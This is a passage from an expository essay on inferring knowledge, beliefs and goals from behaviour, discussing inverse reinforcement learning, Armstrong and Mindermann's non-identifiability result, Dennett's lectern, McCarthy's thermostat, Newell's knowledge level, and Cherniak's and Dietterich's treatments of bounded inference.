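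This is an old difficulty in two fields that infer what people want from what they do, dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and find that in each, many different goals can account for the same behavior. Both fields assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs. Economists explain cases like the 0.1 in the table by supposing that the agent always takes the option that is best for her but sees things the observer can't, so her choices look partly random to him. On that reading, the woman who seems to walk past for no reason has one that is missing from the observer's list.

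*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents that don't discount the future at a constant rate. For example, a person might take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but take $11 in 31 days over $10 in 30. Even with unlimited data, the standard methods can't recover enough about such agents' goals to work out the best behavior for achieving them.

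### The student and the food trucks

People make inferences like the one about the shops all the time. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested how closely people's judgments follow this kind of calculation.

Their participants watched short animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, walking around a campus in search of lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes came to the campus, which had only two parking spots for them. In one animation the student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the other spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked, then goes back to the Korean truck. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best, though the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, and that he had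 wrongly expected to find it behind the building.

Baker and colleagues built a computer model of an ideal observer. It starts with a range of possible preferences and initial beliefs, all about equally probable. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly, and heads for what he likes while trying to save steps. It also assumes that he usually, but not always, takes the best option, and the researchers fitted how often he doesn't to the participants' answers. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the student's preferences and beliefs from his path, as in the table above but with many more rows.

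In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were got 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version in which walking took him no effort got 0.75 and 0.10. Removing false beliefs from the model therefore also made it match people's desire ratings less well, as one would expect if people work out beliefs and desires together.

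The first experiment alone doesn't show that people were reasoning about minds when they rated beliefs, though. Baker and colleagues also tried a crude rule that only tracks which way the triangle moves, with no beliefs or desires in it, and it got 0.77 for beliefs. They fairly object that its predictions fall into two clumps with little variation inside either. The 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad kinds of story. Within a kind, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to what people said.

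The second experiment is better evidence. The researchers told 176 people the agent's order of preference among the carts, and that he would keep searching until he found his favorite of those that were open. This time the participants couldn't see where the carts were, although the agent could once he had a line of sight, so they had to work out the locations from his path. If he looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and then returns to the north, his favorite cart is probably in the west and closed, and his second choice is in the north. Because they knew his goal, people could infer what he had seen from his path. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement rule.

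In both experiments Baker and colleagues compared the model with participants' opinions. The triangle had no beliefs, so nobody could check whether the participants were right about it. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to act rationally even when others don't. The researchers also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because a rational agent would not have behaved that way. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an observer outside the laboratory can't leave out people whose behavior is puzzling.

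### Dropping the assumption of rationality

All these calculations assume that the agent pursues her goals more or less sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the worse problem an observer faces when the agent might not.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to every action in every situation and stands for what she wants. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns wants into behavior. It contains her reasoning and her biases, along with her forgetfulness and false beliefs, so what Newell calls knowledge belongs in the planner. Feeding a reward function into a planner produces a policy, π, which is a complete specification of what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

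*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, so he can already predict everything she will ever do. He only has to split π into the two parts.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof chooses the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. An observer who knows the woman's every move can therefore maintain that she wants bread, or that she wants to be hit by a bus but plans so badly that she ends up buying bread.

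The natural reply is that this is silly and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann take the reply seriously and measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reply then fails for an interesting reason. Take any planner and reward function that fit her. Applying the one to the other gives π, so a program that produces the pair needs only a few more instructions to produce π. No explanation, then, can be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. But a few instructions are also enough to turn a bare description of what she does into any of these:

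- She wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants in any situation is to do the very thing she does.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option available.

All three are absurd, and about as short as an explanation can be. Accounting for a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated, which excludes these three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could then build others that spread the complexity more evenly.

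Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. If she wants bread and plans well, she behaves exactly like an agent who wants to avoid bread but reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that. Negating both the reward function and the planner turns one explanation into the other and adds very little to the length of the program.

"Hardly any" difference in length could still matter. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the lengths differ by at most some constant, and they call a programming language reasonable if that constant feels low enough. In the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a difference of ten digits gives odds of about a thousand to one. If the minus signs add ten digits, a preference for simplicity would favor the woman who wants bread over her mirror image after all.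 The proof neither rules this out nor guarantees it.

That escape is much less promising against the three absurd explanations, because the sensible one is probably much more complex than they are. It has to include how biased she is and in what ways. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, which were irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for things. A sensible planner would have to contain the size of that effect and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, also disagree about which behavior counts as a mistake, so any particular way of dividing her policy contains information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd explanations. They call this a conjecture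 because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", which nobody has. The conjecture is plausible, but the claim that simplicity misleads the observer depends on it. Without it, they have shown only that simplicity doesn't guarantee that he will find the sensible explanation.

How much this matters depends on why the observer is ascribing goals and knowledge. Newell's observer wants to predict, and every explanation that fits π gives the same predictions in every situation, so picking the wrong one doesn't affect his predictions. But someone who wants to help the person being observed needs the right one. A robot that does her shopping has to know whether she wants bread or has been failing to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some goal it can't rule out for which its shortfall is at least half the worst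 possible.

### Assumptions and experiments that separate the explanations

More observation can't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the puzzle, because their observer has already seen everything there is to see. He needs an assumption about how people get from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they argue that people must already share some, because we constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about methods for inferring goals, which all have to assume a particular relation between what an agent wants and what it does.

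Newell's principle of rationality is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the woman who wants nothing and the woman who always picks the worst option. It doesn't exclude the woman whose only wish is to do exactly what she does, but Newell had already refused to count that ranking of choices as an explanation. An observer who has seen only part of her behavior also has a practical reason to reject that ranking, because it doesn't let him predict what she will do in situations he hasn't seen.

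Even after assuming rationality, the observer still has to separate knowledge from goals, as with the two shops. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has three kings and two tens. She loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens, which would give him four. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win the money and thinks Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his manner that he does have them. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about Bob's cards, but she would call in either case.

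**Fixing the goal.** If the observer knows for certain that Alice is there for the money, her call shows that she thinks she has the better hand. Sometimes another person supplies the goal, as the friend did by mentioning bread in the case of the woman walking past the shop, and as Baker and colleagues did by telling people which food the agent preferred. Sometimes the situation makes the goal clear. In tennis, an example from Rawat and Rust, one can assume that the server wants to win, which makes it easier to infer what the server believes. But an observer who fixes the wrong goal can draw the wrong conclusion. If he is sure that the woman wants bread when she actually wants fish, he will give a probability of 0.69 to her knowing of the closure, even though her walk is no evidence for it.

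Suppose Alice sees Bob's cards, and he does have the two tens. She will fold if she wants the money and call if she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could tell whether a real Alice was motivated by money or love by watching what she did when she knew his hand, but they add that we would be relying on a great many normative assumptions.

The same method works for the woman who has walked past the near shop for a month. One morning the shop puts out a large OPEN sign, and she reads it. If she wants the same thing as before and the same 0.9 and 0.1 apply, her going in raises the probability that she had believed the shop was closed from 0.45 to about 0.85, while her walking past again lowers it to 0.24. One morning with the sign reveals more than a year of mornings without it, because explanations that predicted the same behavior on every earlier day now predict different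 behavior. Rawat and Rust report a related result about goals: two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a rational agent's rewards up to a constant.

But the observer has to be sure that the new information reached her. If she didn't notice the sign, her walking past means no more than it did the day before.

**Varying the length of the walk.** The 0.1 in the table allows for people who walk past a shop through inattention or on a whim. Fewer people will do this when the walk is longer. Suppose the far shop is forty minutes away instead of five, so that the chance of walking past the near shop for no reason falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while anyone with a reason still goes. If the observer knows that she wants bread, seeing her walk past the near shop once now raises the probability that she knows of the closure to 0.96, compared with 0.69 for the shorter walk. If he doesn't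 know what she wants, the probability is 0.45, barely more than the 0.40 for the shorter walk. The longer walk makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help him tell which of two good reasons she had for going.

Higher stakes can also change what the agent wants. A woman who would like fish may settle for bread rather than walk forty minutes, and then the 0.9 in the fish rows is too high. The observer could use this, since a woman who still walks past is now less likely to be after fish. But he would have to know how much she likes fish, and he was trying to infer what she wants.

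## Deciding whether the description fits the system at all

The observer who watched the woman walk past the near shop couldn't separate what she knew from what she wanted, but he never doubted that she knew and wanted something. He should doubt that other things do. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett describes a lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and that goal would stay put, as the lectern does.

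Newell's definition seems to count the lectern as having knowledge, because staying put follows from that belief and that goal. If the same reasoning applies to stones and teaspoons, then saying that a person or a program has knowledge conveys no information.

Dennett replies that ascribing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. We already knew it would stay where it was, because heavy furniture doesn't move by itself. An ascription is worth making only if it gives the observer predictions he couldn't get, or couldn't get as easily, from a plainer description.

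### McCarthy's thermostat

A thermostat is a harder case because it responds to its surroundings. John McCarthy discussed it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Newell recognized many of his own points in that essay, but not the idea of a new level.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, whether about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs.

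McCarthy thought an ascription could be legitimate without being useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but defended ascribing them as a simple case that a general theory should cover. Similarly, nobody needs a number system to count zero sheep or one, but arithmetic would be messy without 0 and 1.

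The thermostat's beliefs and goal predict the same switching as the three mechanical rules, and take at least as long to state. Suppose instead that a building's controller can run a boiler, start a heat pump, close vents and lower blinds. On a cold morning, an engineer shuts off the boiler. An observer who knows what the equipment does, and that the controller keeps the offices at 20 degrees, can predict that it will start the heat pump. To predict this from the mechanism, the observer would have to read the program.

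Newell credits his colleague Herbert Simon with the general reason. When a system adapts to its task, its behavior depends on the task and hardly at all on how the system works, so the behavior reveals little about its internal structure. An observer can ignore the controller's wiring because the controller can reach the same temperature in several ways. But the thermostat has only one way to do it, and describing that way amounts to describing the wiring.

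Newell also considered why engineers can talk about very simple components as if they knew things. His answer was that the designer controls both the component's goals and its surroundings, and keeps them narrow. A thermostat on a living room wall normally meets these conditions. If someone holds a lit candle under it, its surroundings are no longer controlled, and the room goes cold. McCarthy's description still covers this case, since the thermostat now believes that the room is too hot. But an observer who thought it wanted a warm room in the way a person does would wrongly expect it to notice the candle.

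### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg calculate whether an ascription "helps" instead of leaving it to taste. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve and work out its outputs from that. People tend to prefer the first description for planets and the second for animals.

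The observer collects many possible descriptions of each kind before he looks at the behavior, and gives each one a weight. He then applies Bayes' rule, as in the case of the two shops:

P(agent | *h*) = *w*_A · M_A(*h*) / (*w*_A · M_A(*h*) + *w*_D · M_D(*h*))

Here *h* is the record of what the system has received and done, and *w*_A and *w*_D are the probabilities he initially gave to "agent" and "device". M_A(*h*) is the weighted average of the record's probability under each goal-seeking model, and M_D(*h*) is the same average for the input-output models.

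Averaging is the main protection against lucky fits. If a collection is large enough, some description in it will fit whatever happens. But the weights in each collection add up to 1, so a very large collection can give each member only a little weight, and one lucky fit adds little to the average.

Orseau, McGill and Legg illustrate the test with the paths of an object moving around a small grid. In a simplified version that is easy to work out by hand, the grid is 5 × 5 with walls around the edge. The object starts in the top left corner, moves right four times, then down four times, ending in the bottom right corner.

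Suppose there are 25 equally weighted agent models, one for each cell the object might want to reach. An agent always moves closer to its cell, and picks at random if two moves would do that. Only the agent that wants the bottom right corner could have made this trip. On each of the first four moves it was equally likely to go down, so it had a 1/16 chance of taking this route, and M_A is 1/25 × 1/16 = 1/400.

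Suppose each device model is a fixed rule that chooses a move based only on which of the object's four sides have a wall, and all such rules have equal weight. The trip passes through four kinds of surroundings: the top left corner, the top edge, the top right corner and the right edge. For each kind, a quarter of the rules give the right move, so M_D is (1/4)^4 = 1/256.

If the observer started out undecided, the probability that the object is an agent is now 0.39. It may well be something that just follows walls. He picks it up and puts it down in the bottom left corner, and it moves right four times to the same corner as before. An agent that wants that corner could only have moved this way, so M_A is still 1/400. A device needs the right rules for two new kinds of surroundings, so M_D falls to 1/4096, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.91. Like the OPEN sign at the shop, the new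 starting point called for a different response to serve the same goal.

The calculation also applies to the lectern. If staying still is added as a fifth option, a fifth of the device rules keep the lectern where it is, while only one of the 25 agents wants that cell, so the probability that the lectern is an agent is 1/6. If somebody then drags it two cells to the left and it doesn't go back, that agent is ruled out too.

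These results depend on which models the observer allows. If a device could sense which cell it was in, its rule would need a separate entry for each of the eight cells on the first trip, and M_D would be (1/4)^8 = 1/65,536. The first trip alone would then give a probability of 0.99 that the system is an agent, instead of the 0.39 the observer got from the same eight moves. This dependence is one sense in which agency is relative in Orseau, McGill and Legg's paper, subtitled *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

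The observer can also make the test uninformative by allowing too many goals. If he allows goals such as "go right until there is a wall, then go down", then for every device there is an agent that behaves the same way. That agent is like the woman in Armstrong and Mindermann's example, who wants only to do exactly what she does. The test is informative only if the observer limits the goals in advance to ones he could recognize in a system he hadn't yet watched.

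### What Newell and Dennett disagreed about

Orseau, McGill and Legg's test compares descriptions of a system. Newell wanted to make a stronger claim, that a system that passes such a test has a knowledge level in the way that a computer has a program. Dennett left the choice of description to the observer.

In 1988 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, including a short commentary by Newell on how the intentional stance related to the knowledge level. That September, the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers, printed Newell's more informal answers to questions from Andrew Basden. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to describe the same phenomena and the same systems. But he saw no more need to speak of an observer taking an intentional stance than of an engineer taking "the electronic-circuits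 stance" when she considers a circuit. He accepted that way of talking but thought it put the emphasis in the wrong place.

Besides the argument that most circuits have no description as logic circuits, Newell had a practical reason for calling levels real. Given a description of a logic circuit or a program, engineers can routinely build a physical system that fits it. They can't do this for every level someone invents, because "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist."

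The knowledge level did poorly by that standard. Nobody could take a list of knowledge and goals and build an agent from it by routine means. Newell speculated that someone might develop a class of systems that were rational by construction, but called this "still mostly hope". The knowledge level also lacks all four features he listed as common to the familiar levels, the first being a description that completely determines the system's behavior. Newell thought it still counted as a level, though it stretched the notion. Basden complains that Newell never justified the claim that levels exist, although he repeated it a decade later in *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993).

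It is also hard to see what would refute the claim. If a person fails to do what her knowledge and goals imply, Newell can say that the knowledge level is only an approximation. He admitted that this looks like "a general purpose dodge", but argued that he had a second theory, the symbol level, to explain the failures. That defense works only if somebody can say which processes failed and predict the next failure from them. Comparison with device models can at least show an observer to be wrong.

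Dennett held that an observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including each twitch of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order. But if they didn't see that he could have placed it with different movements, by phone or by letter, and had the same effect on the market, they would be missing a pattern that is really there.

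Newell and Dennett both thought that an observer could try the description on a system and find that it failed. They seem to disagree about cases where two ascriptions fit a system equally well. Dennett accepted that there might be no further fact to decide between them. Newell insisted that the knowledge level is real, but his definition of knowledge supplies no such fact either, because it makes knowledge whatever yields the right behavior, and both ascriptions do. He can still say that a system really has some knowledge-level description, and Dennett could have agreed to that. Young and West read Newell as a pragmatist, for whom the reality of a general concept is bound up with its practical effects, and on that reading he and Dennett have little left to disagree about.

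### Clancey and the tennis elbow

William Clancey worked on expert systems, which are programs that imitate the judgment of human specialists. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he argued that a knowledge-level description is about an agent and its surroundings together, and that nothing stored inside the agent corresponds to it.

Clancey compares knowledge to disease. Processes in the player alone, or in the racket and the court alone, can't explain tennis elbow, because it results from how the player has interacted with them over time. Computers can have similar problems. One at Stanford crashed every fall, when the first October rains soaked the phone lines to Santa Cruz and overwhelmed it with spurious interrupt characters. Replacing circuit boards would not have fixed it. Clancey thinks that "she knows how to diagnose infections" is the same sort of description. It is an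 observer's summary of how a physician has dealt with patients, charts and colleagues over many cases. Looking for that knowledge in her head is like looking for the university among the members of its colleges, a mistake he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

Clancey supports this with Newell's own sentences. Newell had written that the observer and the agent together run "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge", and he preferred not to call an agent's body of knowledge a memory. He described the knowledge level as an attempt to model behavior as well as possible from information outside the agent, and he defined knowledge entirely in terms of the agent's environment. Clancey's main target was the idea that knowledge is a substance an engineer could extract from an expert and put into a program, and Newell did not support that idea.

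But Newell had not granted all of it. He held that the agent really has a symbol system, whose structures and processes select its actions. When he wrote that knowledge can only be "imagined as the result of interpretive processes operating on symbolic expressions", he added that it requires both processes and data structures, and he located these in the agent. Clancey thinks the observer does the interpreting, by commenting on structures that he can see. Contrary to Newell's theory, Clancey also claims that representations exist only where somebody perceives them, in speech, drawings, programs or silent talking to oneself, and that a person who speaks is not translating from anything inside.

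Tennis elbow is an awkward example for the stronger claim. Months of play cause the injury, but the patient still has a sore elbow when she goes home. Similarly, the man who turns left for his coffee may well turn left at a similar corner in a town he has never visited, so he has brought something with him. The content of his knowledge carries over less well. If somebody moves a thermostat from a living room to an aquarium, nothing inside it changes, but an observer who used to say that it knew the room was cold will now say that it knows the water is cold. Clancey is right that the surroundings help to determine what an agent knows, and Newell could agree, since he defined knowledge by the environment.

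Schmalhofer, Aitken and Bourne (1994), in *Beyond the Knowledge Level*, agreed with Clancey and went further. They called the line between agent and environment artificial at this level of description, and they added skill and performance to knowledge and goals. On their account, these make an agent's behavior intelligible after the fact but do not cause it, and the aim is to describe the behavior coherently in a given context rather than to predict it. This aim would not rule out describing the lectern as wishing to stay at the center of the world, a problem they don't discuss. That description is coherent, and its only fault was that it predicted nothing new.

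### Knowledge without goals

Basden asked in 1988 whether Newell's theory needed goals at all. Newell answered that an abstraction without goals might still be useful, but it would have no law of behavior and so would not be a system level. Other researchers were content with an abstraction that left goals out.

Stanley Rosenschein based his account of what he called situated automata on the idea that one thing can carry information about another. A tree's rings carry information about its age because the two are correlated, though no one supposes that the tree has goals or holds sentences about its age. Similarly, a machine in a certain internal state knows a proposition if that proposition is true whenever the machine is in that state.

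Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi made this idea exact in *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). They describe a system by all the histories that it could go through. If *r* is a history and *m* a moment in it, then

the agent knows φ at (*r*, *m*) exactly when φ is true at every (*r*′, *m*′) at which the agent's internal state is the same.

They apply this to computers that exchange messages. Suppose one machine must send another a single bit, 0 or 1, over a line that sometimes loses messages. It keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgment. When the bit arrives, the receiver knows what it is, since it can be in that state only if the sender sent that bit. When the acknowledgment arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows. But the receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgment got through, so it doesn't know that the sender knows. A programmer can use this to work out when each machine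 may safely stop sending. Neither machine contains a statement about what the other knows.

Rosenschein wanted to build robots this way. As Kirsh (1991) describes the program in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, the designer reasons logically about knowledge in advance and builds the results into the machine as suitable reactions, so the machine doesn't have to reason while it runs. How many skills designers can build in like this is an empirical question. Kirsh reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and held that a designer can often do without an account of what the robot knows, even at the design stage, by connecting well-tuned control systems and adding new ones on top. Brooks's view is about building robots, and an observer who has to predict what a finished robot will do may still find such an account useful.

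On this definition an agent can't know anything false, because the actual situation is always one of those its state allows. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Schmalhofer and colleagues accepted that a thermostat "knows" how to control a room's temperature, but thought it made no sense to say that it knows that it knows. McCarthy also held that a thermostat has no beliefs about its beliefs. Fagin and colleagues' definition does give it second-order knowledge. If the room is cold whenever the thermostat is in a certain state, then in every situation with that state the thermostat knows that the room is cold, so it also knows that it knows.

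### One sensor, two ascriptions

The thermostat's sensor can be a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch when its own temperature falls below 19 degrees, starting the furnace. In all four cases below, the switch is closed and the question is what to ascribe to the thermostat.

| | Knowledge and goals, with the principle of rationality | Knowledge by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use, on a cold day | It wants the room warm and knows that the room is cold | It knows that the room is below 19 degrees |
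| Someone rests a bag of ice on it in a warm room | It wants the room warm and "knows", falsely, that the room is cold | It knows only that the strip is cold |
| Someone cuts the wire to the furnace on a cold day | Nothing, because it has no actions left to explain | It knows that the room is below 19 degrees |
| An electrician reverses the connection, so the closed switch stops the furnace on a cold day | It wants the room cold and knows that it is, or it wants the room warm and mistakes cold for heat | It knows that the room is below 19 degrees |

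The correlational account does best when an electrician has reversed the connection. The reversal doesn't change the correlation between the strip and the room, but someone who reasons from goals now faces the problem of the previous section, in which an agent and its mirror image behave the same way.

If the analyst counts the bag of ice among the possible situations, a closed switch doesn't guarantee a cold room, so the sensor doesn't know that the room is cold even in normal use, when nobody has any ice. If he leaves ice out, the sensor does know in normal use, but he has no account of what it knows on the day someone brings a bag. Whoever lists the possible situations therefore decides how much the sensor knows, much as the observer of the grid set the odds by deciding what a device could sense. An engineer who specifies the conditions in which a product must work has a principled way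 to make this list, but an observer who comes across an unfamiliar machine or animal doesn't.

If the lectern has only one internal state, it knows only what is true in every possible situation, so it knows nothing about today in particular. But an iron bar that lengthens as it warms knows the temperature of the room as well as any thermostat does. This is harmless, because "knows" implies so little on this account. An observer who learns that the bar knows the temperature can use it as a thermometer. To predict what a system will do with its information, the observer has to find out what the state is connected to, or go back to asking what the system wants.

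## Allowing for limited time, memory and effort

On the correlational account, a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. This causes few problems, because nobody expects an iron bar to act on its knowledge. Newell's agents also know everything that follows from what they know, but the assumption matters more for them because an observer is supposed to predict their actions from that knowledge.

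Suppose someone asks a pupil whether 8,051 is a prime number, one divisible only by itself and 1. She knows how to divide, so the answer follows from what she knows. She can try each prime in turn, starting with 2, until she reaches 83, the 23rd, and finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97. At ten seconds a division, this takes almost four minutes. If she has only one minute, she gets as far as 13 and guesses that the number is prime.

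Logicians call everything that follows from a set of statements its logical closure. If the observer ascribes to the pupil the closure of what she has learned, that includes the fact that 8,051 isn't prime. If she also wants to answer correctly, the observer can use the principle of rationality to predict that she will say it isn't prime.

Closure also includes many consequences that nobody could ever think. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak objected to closure in theories of belief in *Minimal Rationality* (1981), at about the time of Newell's address, though he wasn't writing about Newell. He points out that any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

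### What Newell's reply concedes

Newell knew all this. Philosophers had often considered the idea that knowledge is closed in this way and dropped it because counterexamples are easy to find. Newell kept the idea and replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation.

Newell says the knowledge level is a poor approximation for predicting whether a person will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she will know about a new set of mathematical axioms after studying them briefly. It is a good one for predicting that she can find the bedroom in her own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers. He doesn't say what separates the good cases from the bad ones, but in the good ones the person needs few steps, or has practiced them so often that time hardly matters.

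His fallback, a theory of the symbol level, accounts for the pupil's failure. Someone who knows that she tries the primes in order, at ten seconds each, can predict that within a minute she will be right about 8,047, which is 13 × 619, and wrong about 8,051. But that prediction depends on her method and speed. Her knowledge and goals are the same for both numbers, so the knowledge-level description predicts two correct answers.

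So Newell concedes the philosophers' point that no person knows everything that follows from what she knows. He defends only the usefulness of pretending otherwise, which the examples of the bedroom and the column of numbers do support. But calling the pretense an "approximation" suggests that it is also close to the truth. To defend the assumption that people maximize utility, economists compare it to the ideal gas laws, which treat molecules as perfectly elastic points and still describe real gases quite well. Cherniak thinks this comparison is wrong when choosing the best action depends on a hard deduction, such as settling Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had long tried and failed to settle it, so people might do no better than chance at choosing the action. For such cases, he says, a better comparison is with phlogiston, the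 substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released in burning.

*Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994), a later article on Cherniak's arguments, distinguishes idealizations that only simplify quantities, and can be reversed, from degenerate ones that can't. Logical closure looks degenerate to me. A physicist who has ignored friction can add a little of it back. But an agent with unlimited time has no reason to choose which division to try first, to write down partial results or to stop and guess. To adapt the description of this agent to a pupil with one minute, the observer has to add a method of working, which he can't derive from the idealized description.

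Cherniak also explains that theorists rarely notice the problem because they can't work out the hard consequences either, so in practice they ascribe only the ones that people can reach. Similarly, an observer who is as slow at division as the pupil won't ascribe to her the knowledge that 8,051 is 83 × 97, because he doesn't have it. An observer with a calculator will expect too much of her, like the expert on bus routes.

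Newell's practical remedy is to add a few assumptions about processing to the description of what someone knows, as he advised for forgetful or hurried people. This gives a mixed description, such as "She knows how to divide, and she can do six divisions in a minute". Because the knowledge level is so incomplete, he accepts that such descriptions may become the norm. But he admits that we have "no good way of determining exactly what inferences will be known".

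He also discusses a second kind of mixture, in which a designer describes the parts of a program at the knowledge level. She may decide that one component will pass the robot's location to another before deciding how either will store it. She must replace every such description with data structures and processes before the program can run.

### Letting the system compute for as long as it likes

To say exactly what a learning program knows, Dietterich removes the limits on time and memory instead of describing them. A program may miss an opportunity that it would have found with more time, so he ascribes knowledge based on what it would do if it had unlimited time and memory before choosing each action. Nobody can run a program forever, but a programmer can often tell from the code whether more time would change the result.

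This differs from logical closure because the program still has to use its own processes. A pupil who can divide only by single-digit numbers will never discover that 83 divides 8,051, however long she has. By Dietterich's definition, she doesn't know that 8,051 isn't prime, although a logician could derive it from what she has learned about numbers.

His main example is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but the proofs are slow. Someone then shows it a pair that is safe to stack. The upper object has a volume of 3 and a density of 2, so it weighs 6, and the lower one has a volume of 5 and a density of 4, so it weighs 20. The program proves from its theory that this pair is safe, looks at which facts the proof used, and extracts a general rule: *x* can go on *y* if

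volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < volume(*y*) × density(*y*).

From then on it can multiply and compare instead of constructing a proof. This is much faster, but with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before it saw the example, so Dietterich concludes that it has gained no knowledge. He calls this symbol-level learning, and contrasts it with what happens when a user tells a database that already holds "all men are mortal" that Homer is a man. Without being told that, the database could not have worked out that Homer is mortal, however long it computed.

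The pupil can also get faster without learning anything in this sense. She might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and remember that a difference of two squares is always a product, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). That would give her the answer in seconds. But she would have found it anyway by trying every prime, so by Dietterich's definition she knows no more about 8,051 than before.

This definition is useful to a programmer because it specifies what must not change when she makes a program faster, but it is nearly useless to an observer who has to predict behavior within a time limit. With unlimited time, a simple chess program that follows every line of play to the end would play perfectly. By this definition, then, it knows how to play perfectly, although in a real game it would run out of time before making its first move.

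Dietterich describes a case in which the answer to whether a system gained knowledge depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The program LEX solved calculus integration problems by trying one operation after another, and learned rules of thumb about which operation to try. The whole program gained no knowledge, because it could already solve every solvable problem given enough time. But the part that stored the rules of thumb did gain knowledge, because it could give no advice before training.

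### Requiring some inferences but not all

Cherniak starts from the fact that people predict one another's behavior quite successfully. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that a woman has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and she runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that smoke meant fire and that fire would destroy it.

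Holmes would have had no basis for this prediction if believing something required no rationality. If a belief were just a sentence that someone would agree to, his opponent could agree that her photograph was about to burn and do nothing about it. Holmes also couldn't have predicted her using a theory that requires her to take every action that makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Everyone is sometimes careless or forgetful, so on that theory nobody has beliefs, and Holmes would have had none to reason from. Cherniak argues that since Holmes did predict her, the requirement we actually use must lie in between. Cherniak's condition is that someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would make "some but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that seem useful to her.

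A person who lives below a dam, and believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, should at least sometimes conclude that it is time to leave. If she never draws conclusions like this, she doesn't have the beliefs. Pointless inferences aren't enough, because she could go from "it is raining" to "it is raining and it is raining", and so on, making sound inferences forever without ever deciding to leave. Cherniak adds that she must also not do too many things that make no sense given her beliefs. Otherwise a creature that moved at random would, given enough time, qualify as believing anything.

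Cherniak's argument by elimination shows that the requirement lies somewhere between none and perfection, but not where. "Some" inferences could be two or two thousand. He accepts that the condition is vague and supports only limited predictions on its own. To make it more precise, he says, the observer needs a theory of which inferences are feasible for the agent and a theory of its memory.

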